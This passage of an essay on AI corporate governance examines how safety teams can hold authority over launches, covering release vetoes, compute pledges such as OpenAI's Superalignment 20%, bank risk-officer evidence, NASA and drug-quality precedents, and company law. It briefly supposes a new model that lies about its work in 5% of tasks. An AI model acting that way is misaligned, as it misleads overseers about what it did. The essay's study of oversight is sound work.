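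Some of the strongest criticism came from people who want AI companies to slow down much more. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but not far enough. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, want to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China. They think it would take many years to make the risk very small, so a six-week delay would achieve little by itself. Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

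### How a veto differs from a budget

A release veto suits rare and severe harms better than a loss budget does. An AI developer makes too few major releases for mistakes made under a budget to average out, and a single mistake could be disastrous. A veto also can't be used up, whereas a safety team that had used its whole budget on two earlier delays would be unable to stop the release of a model that helps people make biological weapons.

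Unlike spending a budget, vetoing a launch puts a safety team in direct conflict with colleagues who have worked for months on a particular product and have a launch date planned. If the team does this three times in a year, executives may start to look for a more agreeable head of safety.

These disputes are harder for a safety team to win when the harm is rare. Suppose delaying a launch by a month would cost $300 million, and the model has a 1 in 500 chance of causing $300 billion of damage. The expected damage is $600 million, so the delay is worthwhile for society if the extra work removes more than half of the risk. But in 499 cases out of 500, nothing terrible would have happened even without the delay, so a team that is right every time can still seem to raise only false alarms. Much of the damage it prevents would also have fallen on people outside the company.

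A company could avoid some of these confrontations by giving the safety team a limited power to delay launches as well as a veto. For example, the team might be able to delay launches by a total of six weeks a year without permission, and use its veto only when a model fails a test the company agreed on beforehand. OpenAI's framework doesn't include such a power. If it did, the testers who thought GPT-4o seemed slightly off could have delayed the launch by two weeks to find out why.

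## What becomes of promised shares of computing power and staff?

An extra two weeks would have helped the GPT-4o testers only if they had the people and chips to run more tests. A resource share reserves both for safety work in advance. Like a loss budget, it costs the company money, because chips that run safety experiments can't serve customers or train the next model. The best-known example is OpenAI's 2023 pledge to use a fifth of its computing power for work on controlling future AI. The team at the centre of the pledge reportedly never received close to that much.

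### What OpenAI promised

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a co-founder, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI said it would devote "20% of the compute [computing power] we've secured to date" to the problem over the next four years.

Because OpenAI used the words "to date", the amount it promised was based on the compute it had in July 2023, excluding anything it would buy later. OpenAI also promised the compute for work on the problem rather than to the Superalignment team. It called the team its main bet in basic research but expected many other teams to contribute.

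Most people understood the pledge more simply. Leike wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The South China Morning Post described the pledge as 20% of the computing power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include later purchases. Many people, including some at OpenAI, also assumed that all of it was for the new team.

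### What the Superalignment team received

Ten months later, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that OpenAI had never allocated the 20%. Half a dozen people who knew the team's work told him the team got far less, through the company's ordinary compute budget, which leaders reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budgets, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, helped make the decisions.

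OpenAI, McGrew and Murati didn't respond to Kahn's questions. His sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. But Leike said much the same under his own name after he resigned, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

Five of the sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when the board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and then rehired him after staff rebelled. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never came back to work. The sources said he was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the shortages had existed from the start. If the majority is right, the team's supply of chips depended on one executive's influence, a dependence that a reserved share is supposed to prevent.

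Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. According to Holmes in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, the company said it had moved them into its wider research arm instead of keeping them "cloistered". Researchers who work beside the people building a model may hear about problems sooner. But the move also makes a resource share much harder to check, because safety researchers and everyone else now draw on the same budget. Fortune (2024) named eight safety researchers who had left by August, including John Schulman, another co-founder.

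Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and said they wanted to focus more on testing models in development than on theories about future ones. US senators later asked whether the company still planned to honour the 20% pledge. In August 2024, Altman posted that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. He presented this as OpenAI's pledge from the previous July, but left out the words "secured to date", which had limited the amount.

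In April 2026, a New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gave a more specific figure. According to Tech Brew, it put the team's share at around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that the article drew on memos by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever.

### A fifth of what?

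Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power when it made the pledge, and its capacity triples every year. If the safety team keeps a fixed 20 units, its share falls to 6.7% after one year, 2.2% after two and 0.7% after three, even though nobody has cut its allocation.

The tripling is only an assumption, but OpenAI's capacity has grown quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Both its share and the world's total were smaller a year earlier.

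The four-year period caused a separate problem. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the compute in the fourth year. If capacity is 100 units in the first year and triples each year after that, the team would get very different amounts:

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
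|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of each year's capacity | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 |
| 20% of the 2023 capacity, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% of the 2023 capacity, every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 1% of the 2023 capacity for three years, then the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

The most generous reading gives 40 times as much as the least generous ones. "Secured to date" rules out the first row, but the other three are defensible. A team that received 1% to 2% in its first year therefore couldn't prove that OpenAI had broken its promise, since the company could still have planned to provide most of the compute in the fourth year, which ends in July 2027.

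A company can avoid this by promising a percentage of its current capacity and recalculating it every quarter. But the team's compute may then grow faster than the team can use it. In the first row, it grows 27-fold in three years, and 25 researchers probably couldn't design enough good experiments to use it all. A company that promises a share of compute also needs to make a matching promise about staff, or much of the compute will sit idle until another team asks for it.

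### Old chips and low priority

A team can also receive its full percentage of chips and still get less computing power than it expected. Suppose a company has 900 new chips and 100 old ones that are a third as fast. If it gives its safety team all the old ones, the team has 10% of the chips but only about 3.6% of the computing power. Some experiments on the newest models may not run on the old chips.

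Priority matters as well. A large training experiment might need hundreds of chips for two weeks without a break. If a product team can take those chips whenever it has a launch, the safety team may average its full share over the quarter and still never finish the experiment. A useful promise would specify which chips the team gets and who may interrupt its work.

Outsiders can't tell whether the company has kept its promise unless it publishes how much it has given the team. The public learned about the Superalignment team's compute only because people spoke to reporters. Lifland (2026) proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that AI companies regularly report how much of their compute goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that independent auditors check the reports. He mainly wants these reports as a step towards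 slowing AI development, but they would also show whether a safety team was getting its share.

### What counts as safety research?

The most ambitious proposal for a fixed share appeared in Science the month OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Unlike a fixed amount of compute, a share of the budget grows with the company and covers salaries as well as chips.

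The usual reply is that a company can reach a third by relabelling work it already does. For example, OpenAI's 2023 announcement lists reinforcement learning from human feedback among current techniques for aligning AI. This method trains a model to give the kinds of answers people rate highly. It makes a chatbot less likely to say something dangerous, but it also makes the chatbot a better product, so the company would pay for it anyway.

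Suppose a company spends $200 million of its $3 billion research budget on safety. To reach a third, it has to spend $1 billion. If it relabels $600 million of human-feedback training as safety research, it needs to find only another $200 million. It then reports five times as much safety spending, although the real amount has only doubled. Doubling it would still be worth something, so relabelling seems to me a reason to define safety research strictly rather than to give up on fixed shares.

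In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to limit the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. They try to define this work so that companies can't escape the limit if they "adjust or reframe their activities", and they therefore count doubtful cases as capabilities work. If a company applied the same rule to the share of computing power or staff it had promised to safety research, anyone who wanted a project to count toward that share would have to show that it was clearly safety research.

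A strict rule would exclude some valuable work too. The Superalignment team's main goal was to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person. Such a system could probably also do other AI research, so much of the team's work might not have counted towards the 20%.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) would cap the compute used for capabilities research instead of setting a minimum for safety. In their invented example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 19% to serve customers and 4% for other research, which includes safety. After the company cuts capabilities research to 19%, customers get 51% and other research gets 11%. Most of the freed compute goes to paying customers, which makes the cap easier for a company to afford. But a safety team can't rely on a cap alone, because the company still chooses how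 much of the freed compute to give it.

### What AI developers have reported recently

Anthropic has published an estimate that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research led by AI systems took about 12%.

The 6% leaves out the compute that serves customers, so safety's share of everything Anthropic runs could be lower. In Larsen and Dean's example, the company's non-capabilities research is 4% of all its compute but about 6% of its research compute. If the company also counted the 4% it uses for classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, it could report 8% of all its compute as safety's share.

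The share in a single week can also be misleading. If safety experiments use 6 units of compute out of 100 and the company starts a training run that needs another 100, safety's share drops to 3% even though the safety team still has the same 6 units. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic warned that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a leading model, so the share doesn't measure the company's total effort. If people are scarcer than chips, the 100 or more technical employees Anthropic moved to safety work in November may matter more than a few extra percentage points of compute.

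Anthropic reported the 6% as a measurement and didn't promise to keep it there, though it mentioned reserving resources for safety as one possible use of such figures. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also says Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these numbers from inside the company. That would make a future promise easier to check than OpenAI's was.

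If Anthropic ever makes such a promise, it will also have to choose between a percentage and a fixed amount. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion, so a fixed amount that looks generous today could be a very small part of what Anthropic runs in a few years.

OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. That figure happens to match the 2023 pledge, but it is the running cost of a safeguard, and no safety team can spend it on research. The company says it won't bill customers for this cost (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). In November, OpenAI also pledged $2 million for outside research on children and AI (OpenAI, *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*). That is a fixed sum rather than a share, so it won't grow with the company.

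Publications are a rougher measure. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used an AI model to sort the titles of company blog posts and papers, and found that safety's share of Anthropic's output had clearly fallen. According to the analysis, though, Anthropic may be doing as much safety research as before while publishing more about its products. Titles also don't show how many people or chips a project used.

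### What a team can do with its share

A reserved share lets a safety team look for problems without asking permission for each experiment. Even with little compute, the Superalignment team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. Kahn's source said the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Evidence from such experiments can change a decision, as the test results for GPT-6.1 Astra probably did. But having computing power doesn't give a team any say over what the company does with its findings. Suppose a safety team uses its share to find that a new model lies about its work in 5% of tasks, and to develop a fix that makes the model 10% slower. The product team can still launch the model without the fix.

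A team with a release veto and no compute could stop that launch, but it might never learn about the lying, because it would have to rely on the tests the product team chose to run.

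## Which internal arrangements protect a team's authority?

Executives can remove much of a safety team's authority by changing the team or narrowing what it reviews, so they rarely need to revoke its veto or budget openly. Suppose the social network gives its 40 safety staff a veto over ranking changes. A year later, the chief executive moves 30 of them into product groups, leaves the top job empty when the head of safety resigns, and decides that only "major" ranking changes need review. The company's rules still include the veto, but the ten remaining staff review few launches.

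Since 2022, several large companies have broken up teams that worked on responsible AI or on the long-term risks of AI:

| Date | Team | What the company did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Twitter's machine-learning ethics team | Laid off nearly all of it, along with about half of the company's staff | Elon Musk, the new owner, said Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day |
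| March 2023 | Microsoft's ethics and society team | Laid off the last few members, after moving most of the others elsewhere in 2022 | The layoffs were part of 10,000 job cuts, and Microsoft said other groups would carry on the work |
| November 2023 | Meta's responsible AI team | Moved most members to its generative AI group | It wanted them closer to the development of its products |
| May 2024 | OpenAI's Superalignment team | Reassigned the remaining members | It wanted their work to be part of its wider research |
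| October 2024 | OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which advised on preparing for very capable AI | Moved the staff to other teams when their leader, Miles Brundage, left | It supported his wish to do policy research outside the company |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's Mission Alignment team | Reassigned its handful of members | It called this a routine reorganisation |

Twitter and Microsoft laid people off as part of much wider job cuts, while Meta and OpenAI moved most of the staff to other teams. Meta, and OpenAI in the case of Superalignment, argued that safety staff are more useful when they work beside the people who build the models and products. That may be true for finding and fixing problems, but staff who move into a product group also start reporting to a manager who has a launch date to meet. In a recording that reporters obtained, a Microsoft vice-president told the ethics and society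 team in 2022 that senior executives wanted to get OpenAI's models to customers very quickly. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, but cut a team that had helped designers apply them.

Companies can also change the rules or leave jobs empty. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training. OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness in December 2025, after earlier heads had moved to other work. In July 2026, it disputed a report that it had disbanded the team. Most of the teams in the table gave advice or did research, so what happened to them is weak evidence about how long a formal veto would last.

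### Protecting the team and its head

One common proposal is to have the head of safety report to the board instead of to the head of a product. Managers influence their subordinates' pay, staff and promotion, so a head of safety who reports to a product head risks all three by opposing a launch. Directors have no launch targets, but they may meet only six times a year, while launch meetings are weekly. The head of safety therefore needs a particular director she can call between board meetings, and probably a second reporting line to the chief executive for everyday work.

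Requiring executives to put overrides in writing makes it harder for them to ignore the team quietly. An executive who wants to launch against the team's ruling has to sign a short document that gives the team's objection, the harm it expects and the reason for going ahead. The board can then count the overrides and ask about the ones that went badly. However, the rule gives executives a reason to press the team to soften its ruling before anyone writes it down. Lawyers may also keep the documents confidential. One interviewee in Hadley and colleagues' research on algorithm review boards said audit paperwork isn't useful when companies use legal privilege to hide it.

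A company can also require the board's consent before anyone removes the head of safety. Under rules from FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, a bank's governing body appoints and removes the chief risk officer. For an AI company, the requirement should also cover large cuts to the team, because a chief executive who can't fire the head of safety could still reduce her staff from 40 to four. The requirement offers little protection if the same person controls the company and its board. Musk made himself Twitter's only director when he bought it, so he could have given the board's consent himself.

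Pay arrangements can also help protect a team's authority. Suppose the head of safety can earn a bonus of $400,000, half of which depends on the company reaching its revenue target. If delaying a launch makes the company miss the target, the delay costs her $200,000. The company can stop tying her bonus to revenue, but technology companies also pay people in shares, and a delay may lower the share price. Shares she can't sell for several years are better than shares she can sell next month, because she would also lose money if a scandal lowered the price in the third year.

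It is hard to decide what the team leader's bonus should depend on. Paying her more for each problem her team finds will lead the team to report more trivial problems, and paying her more for each review it completes will lead it to review launches too quickly.

Under a "no launch without sign-off" rule, the release software won't publish a change until a safety reviewer has approved it. This protects the team against neglect as well as opposition, because product teams can't launch while the reviewer's job is empty and so will want somebody to fill it. If changes went ahead whenever no reviewer objected, a company could speed up launches by leaving the job empty.

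The rule can also overwhelm a small team. If 30 changes arrive each month and the team can review ten, 60 will be waiting after three months, and executives will want to scrap the rule. The team needs a fast route for minor changes. A finance interviewee told Hadley and colleagues that low-risk approvals could be almost instant, but a health interviewee said full approval could take more than a year for a tool used with electronic health records.

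Finally, staff need a safe way to tell directors that managers have ignored a warning. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and its documents allowed it to cancel the shares of people who refused. Altman said the company had never cancelled anyone's shares, and it dropped the terms after they became public. A protected channel lets staff inform directors, but it doesn't oblige the directors to act.

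### Did strong risk officers make banks safer?

Banks provide the best statistical evidence on these protections. Many had chief risk officers long before the 2007–2008 financial crisis, which tested all of them at once. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) studied 72 listed US bank holding companies that held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007.

They combined six facts about each bank into an index of how strong and independent its risk management was. Four concerned the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two concerned the board's risk committee: whether any independent member had worked in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average.

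The researchers' main outcome was "tail risk", the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about 13 days). This loss averaged 4.7%. When a bank's index was one standard deviation higher, its tail risk the next year was 5.4% lower than at otherwise similar banks. When the researchers instead compared each bank with itself in other years, the difference was 13.2%. Both differences are relative to the 4.7% average, so the loss would fall to about 4.4% or 4.1%.

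Banks with a higher index just before the crisis also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns during it. But strong risk management may not have caused all of this. A cautious bank might both take fewer risks and give its risk officer a better job. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation in the Russian financial crisis of 1998. Banks that had done badly then had weaker risk management in later years, and didn't strengthen it more than other banks.

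Comparing a bank with itself over time controls for a permanently cautious culture, but not for a change in culture. A new chief executive might cut risky trading and promote the risk officer in the same year. The researchers ran further tests and concluded that such changes couldn't explain the whole result, though they considered the two explanations very hard to separate. The index measures rank, pay and oversight, but not whether a risk officer could stop a trade.

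Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, examined the reporting lines of banks' chief risk officers. Among 372 US banks, those with a chief risk officer on the executive board had no better share returns in the crisis than the others. At 85 of the larger banks, where the researchers knew the reporting lines, $100 of shares bought in July 2007 was worth an average of $74 at the end of 2008. After adjusting for differences such as size and capital, they found that the shares were worth about $24 more if the risk officer reported to the board, and about $28 less if the officer reported to the chief executive, than at banks with neither arrangement.

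That is a huge difference for a reporting line to make, and it is based on very few banks. Only seven risk officers reported to the board and six to the chief executive. If one of those six banks had lost an extra $60 for an unrelated reason, the group's average would have fallen by $10. Aebi and colleagues also had no good way to rule out other causes, and they measured what happened to shareholders, not to customers or the public.

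Aebi and colleagues' results suggest that how often a risk committee meets matters more than whether a bank has one. Having a committee was associated with a return about 31 percentage points lower, but each yearly meeting was associated with a return about 5 points higher. A committee therefore had to meet at least seven times a year to be associated with better returns, and the average committee met about four times. They also warn that a stronger risk function may lower a bank's performance in normal years. Safety teams face the same problem, since their cost is visible every quarter and their benefit may appear only in a crisis.

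### When appointing a risk officer didn't help

Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, found that appointing a chief risk officer could lead a bank to take more risk. They examined the use of derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on other assets, at the 157 largest US banks from 1995 to 2010. Banks with a chief risk officer made substantially more use of the riskiest kinds, such as swaps and credit derivatives, but not of older and safer kinds, such as futures.

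The researchers suggest two reasons. One is that risk managers had lost influence during the 1990s boom and tried to regain it by promising profits. According to the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked when the study came out, they stopped emphasising their ability to reduce risk and instead offered to maximise "risk-adjusted returns". The new officers therefore tended to favour derivatives. The other reason is that traders may have policed themselves less once someone else had the job of watching risk. Walk had a similar worry about product teams under a loss budget.

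Pernell and colleagues also expected the effect to depend on the chief executive's financial incentives. Chief executives whose pay rewarded risk would encourage the use of the new derivatives, while those with large stakes they couldn't easily sell would limit it. If that is right, changing only the risk officer's pay may not be enough.

The order of events could still mislead us, because a bank that planned to trade more derivatives had a good reason to appoint a risk officer first. Ellul and Yerramilli found stronger risk management at banks with larger derivatives businesses. Canadian banks are also puzzling, because many appointed chief risk officers before the crisis but they had far less trouble with derivatives.

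A change in the law allowed a better test of cause and effect. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required US banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board. It required those with at least $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer who reported to both the chief executive and the committee. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that had already made them, using data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015.

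For example, suppose the usual daily swing in share prices fell from 3% to 2% at banks that had to appoint a risk officer, and from 2.8% to 1.8% at banks that already had one. Risk fell by one percentage point in both groups, so the drop can't be attributed to the appointments. The researchers found that risk fell after the law passed, but they found no separate effect from risk committees and weak evidence that chief risk officers increased risk. When they compared banks just above and just below the size thresholds, neither requirement made a difference.

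Banks used the word "risk" an average of 170 times in their annual filings in 2005 and 322 times in 2015. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) notes that JPMorgan lost $6 billion on a trading strategy in 2012 despite having both a risk committee and a chief risk officer.

These studies conflict less than they seem to. Ellul and Yerramilli measured the standing of risk officers, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured what happened when the law forced banks to create the job. A bank can comply by appointing somebody it intends to ignore, and the researchers couldn't tell from public filings whether new officers really had access to the board. For AI companies, this is a fairly strong reason to doubt that a new title or committee will achieve much alone. The evidence that high rank and a line to the board help is encouraging but not conclusive.

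### Stopping a drug batch or a shuttle launch

Section 211.22 of the US drug manufacturing rules requires each company to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject every batch, as well as ingredients, packaging and labels. If a tablet has to contain between 90% and 110% of the dose on its label, and tests of a $2 million batch find 87%, the company has to reject the batch, even if the sales department badly needs it.

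The unit also approves or rejects the specifications that affect a drug's strength, quality and purity, so the production manager can't get the batch approved by lowering the minimum to 85%. Safety teams at AI companies often lack this power over specifications, so an executive who can't overrule a failed test may be able to change the pass mark. Quality units at drug companies do have this power, but government inspectors often find units that haven't followed their own written procedures.

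NASA strengthened its engineers' authority after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of foam had hit the wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers didn't obtain them. The accident investigators found that engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, when managers should have had to show it was safe. Facebook's integrity team and many other advisers have had the same burden of proof.

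The investigators recommended an independent technical authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on any exceptions to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for costs or schedules. NASA set up such an authority under its chief engineer and later divided the role among engineering, safety and medical staff outside the project managers' chain of command.

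In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded a "no-go" for the next shuttle launch because foam could still come off the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, who ran the agency, overruled them. He accepted a risk to the shuttle but thought that if it was damaged, the crew could shelter on the International Space Station. Scolese and O'Connor didn't appeal, partly for the same reason, and the shuttle returned safely in July.

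The safe return doesn't prove that Griffin was right, since even risky launches usually succeed. But everyone knew who had objected, who had made the decision and why. Objecting didn't end Scolese's career, and he became NASA's acting head in 2009. An AI company could copy this procedure without waiting for better tests or new laws. If OpenAI's testers had formally recorded their doubts about GPT-4o in 2025 under such a procedure, an executive would have had to explain in writing why good A/B test results outweighed them.

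### What AI companies can't copy so easily

A drug company's quality unit works from agreed standards. Chemists know how to measure the dose in a tablet, and the company usually can't loosen an approved specification without the regulator's permission. No similar agreement exists on how often an AI model may help with a cyberattack, so OpenAI had to decide for itself whether Astra's safeguards were good enough. If people can dispute what counts as good enough, a veto depends much more on the standing of the person who uses it.

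Drug companies and banks also expect outside inspections, which give internal staff a reason to insist on proper records. Lenders' fair-lending teams relied on examiners in the same way. An AI safety team without inspectors has to give executives another reason to take its rulings seriously.

Hadley and colleagues interviewed 17 people about algorithm review boards in 2023, so their findings describe an early stage of AI governance. All the finance boards and most of the health boards could stop an algorithm, while the single technology board and the single government board could only advise. Ten interviewees said that responsible-AI work succeeded when companies built it into existing systems such as risk management, and six credited support from leaders. Thirteen mentioned tension between responsible AI and profit.

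The boards also differed in whether reviewing was part of anyone's job. Five relied on volunteers, and one interviewee said it was hard to get timely work from people who had other priorities. A product manager can easily delay until a volunteer's own boss wants her back on her regular work. The other three boards, including both finance boards, made membership part of certain jobs.

In a few organisations, one person had the power to approve algorithms. This made decisions faster, but interviewees worried about conflicts of interest and about what would happen when that person left. A committee is harder to remove all at once, but each member can avoid blame more easily. A company could combine the two by letting a committee decide and requiring one named executive to sign any override.

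MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team* reports a similar preference for mixed arrangements, with 11 of its 12 experts favouring a central team alongside responsibility within each business unit. The article warns that, without clear decision rights, the central team will have responsibility but not the authority it needs. This is expert opinion, and the article doesn't test whether such teams last longer.

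Even a board with clear powers may struggle to show that it is worth keeping. Nearly all the interviewees found it hard to define success. Boards counted reviews, approvals or overdue problems, but nobody said what level would be good. One interviewee said responsible-AI staff were often among the first to lose their jobs because they did poorly on measures based on code or efficiency. Some organisations counted, or wanted to count, the problems they caught before launch. A board that had caught 12 serious faults in a year would have evidence of its value to show an executive looking for jobs to cut, provided somebody outside the board agreed that the faults were serious.

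## What outside rules hold a company to its own arrangement?

A board that gives its safety team a veto can later take it back. Suppose the social network's directors promise the team a loss budget of $10 million a quarter for three years, then cancel it after one year because revenue has fallen. The team is part of the company, so it can't sue to keep the money, and it can complain only to the directors who cancelled it. In much the same way, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training by adopting a new policy.

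A promise is harder to withdraw if someone outside management will learn of the change and has the power to object. That could be a stockholder, a trust, a state attorney general or a regulator.

### How much profit may directors give up?

Company law rarely stops directors from accepting a loss for the sake of safety. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, and Delaware courts apply the "business judgment rule", which means they don't second-guess directors who inform themselves, have no personal stake in a decision and honestly believe it will benefit the company. The social network's directors could approve a ranking change that costs $30 million a year if they expect it to keep users and advertisers in the long run, without having to prove that it will.

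Directors would be in more trouble if they said that stockholders would never benefit. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge ruled against the controlling stockholders of the classified-ads site Craigslist, who had taken defensive measures against eBay to preserve the site's community-minded culture. The judge held that directors of an ordinary for-profit company can't openly pursue a policy of not maximising its value for stockholders. In practice, directors can nearly always point to some long-term benefit. But the business judgment rule protects them as well when they cancel a safety budget as when they fund one.

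Directors have more freedom in a public benefit corporation, which both OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen to be. They must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a public benefit named in its charter, so they could defend the $30 million loss even if they expected no financial return.

The balancing duty is difficult to enforce. Only stockholders with at least 2% of the shares can sue over it, although in a listed company $2 million worth is enough if that is less. A user harmed by the product has no claim under this rule. Directors satisfy the duty if their decision was informed, disinterested and one that some sensible person would approve. A majority of the voting stock can also end the company's public benefit status, unless the charter sets a higher bar. Elon Musk's xAI, which was registered in Nevada, gave up that status in 2024.

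### The duty to watch the biggest risks

Under *Caremark*, a 1996 Delaware case, directors can be personally liable if they make no attempt to monitor serious risks. Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* explains that directors must make a good faith effort to set up a reasonable board-level monitoring and reporting system. They breach this duty if they utterly fail to set one up, and courts have also let cases proceed against directors who had a system but consciously ignored its warnings. Companies can shield directors from damages for carelessness, but not for breaching this duty, because courts treat the breach as disloyalty.

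For two decades, stockholders almost never won these cases. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let one go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no committee for food safety and no regular time to discuss it, and its minutes showed no sign that the reports had reached it. The court called food safety "mission critical" for a company that makes only ice cream. The case later settled for $60 million.

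A stockholder could argue that model safety is just as critical for a company that makes only AI models. The D&O Diary's *AI governance is a fiduciary duty* (2026) goes further, arguing that directors can be liable even at a company that only buys an AI tool, if they treat it as ordinary software. Many boards would have little evidence of oversight to show a court. *Board Oversight and Artificial Intelligence* (Geltzer, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which only a minority of boards had adopted formal governance frameworks or clear metrics for overseeing AI.

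The duty helps a safety team get its warnings to the board. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in. If a stockholder sued over this, much would depend on whether the directors had a system meant to bring them those concerns. A director who knows this has a personal reason to want regular reports from the head of safety.

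However, the duty gives the team no say over the launch. If directors hear its objection, discuss it for an hour and approve the launch anyway, the business judgment rule will probably protect them. The cases are also about harm to the company. When Boeing's directors settled a similar claim over two fatal crashes of its 737 MAX, their insurers paid $237.5 million to Boeing, not to the victims' families. And courts are much more willing to punish directors for ignoring illegal conduct than for taking a risk that the law allows, so the duty is strongest where another law already regulates the harm.

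### The conditions on OpenAI

OpenAI accepted stricter terms because it began as a charity. State attorneys general supervise charities' assets, so OpenAI needed those of Delaware and California not to oppose its plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation. They agreed in October 2025, on conditions that included these:

- The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
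- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. It can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, can't sit on the company's board, but can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its members.

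The second condition goes well beyond what an ordinary public benefit corporation has to do. If a release is unsafe, the directors aren't supposed to consider lost sales at all, even if they amount to $300 million. Executives could still argue that a problem isn't about safety, or that the mission requires a fast release.

The committee is also less separate from the company than it looks on paper. When the conditions took effect, Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The conditions gave OpenAI a year to have a second such director. It is not publicly known whether the committee has ever used its power to halt a release.

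OpenAI has to tell the attorneys general before it makes significant changes to its governance, so it can't rewrite these terms without their knowledge. But it could negotiate new terms with them, and a future attorney general might care less about enforcing the old ones. Employees and users have no direct way to enforce the terms.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic gave outsiders a role in its governance, though no regulator required it to. According to Fortune's October 2026 account of the company's filing to go public, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. The trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, so delaying a model does not cost them money. On almost all other matters, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote, and the seven co-founders hold that share through a joint company.

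This arrangement protects Anthropic's safety decisions from its investors. If the pause that began in November 2026 proved expensive, shareholders couldn't replace the board to end it. The arrangement does much less to protect a safety team from the founders, who run the company. The trustees can't stop a launch. They could elect different directors if executives kept overruling the head of safety, but that is slow, and they would need to know about the overrides.

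The trust's power has no end date, although the filing allows for amendments. When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it said a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. If that is still the rule and the founders' share counts in the vote, the founders could block any change. They lose their extra votes if the number of founders in the joint company stays below three for 90 days.

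### What the laws require inside a company

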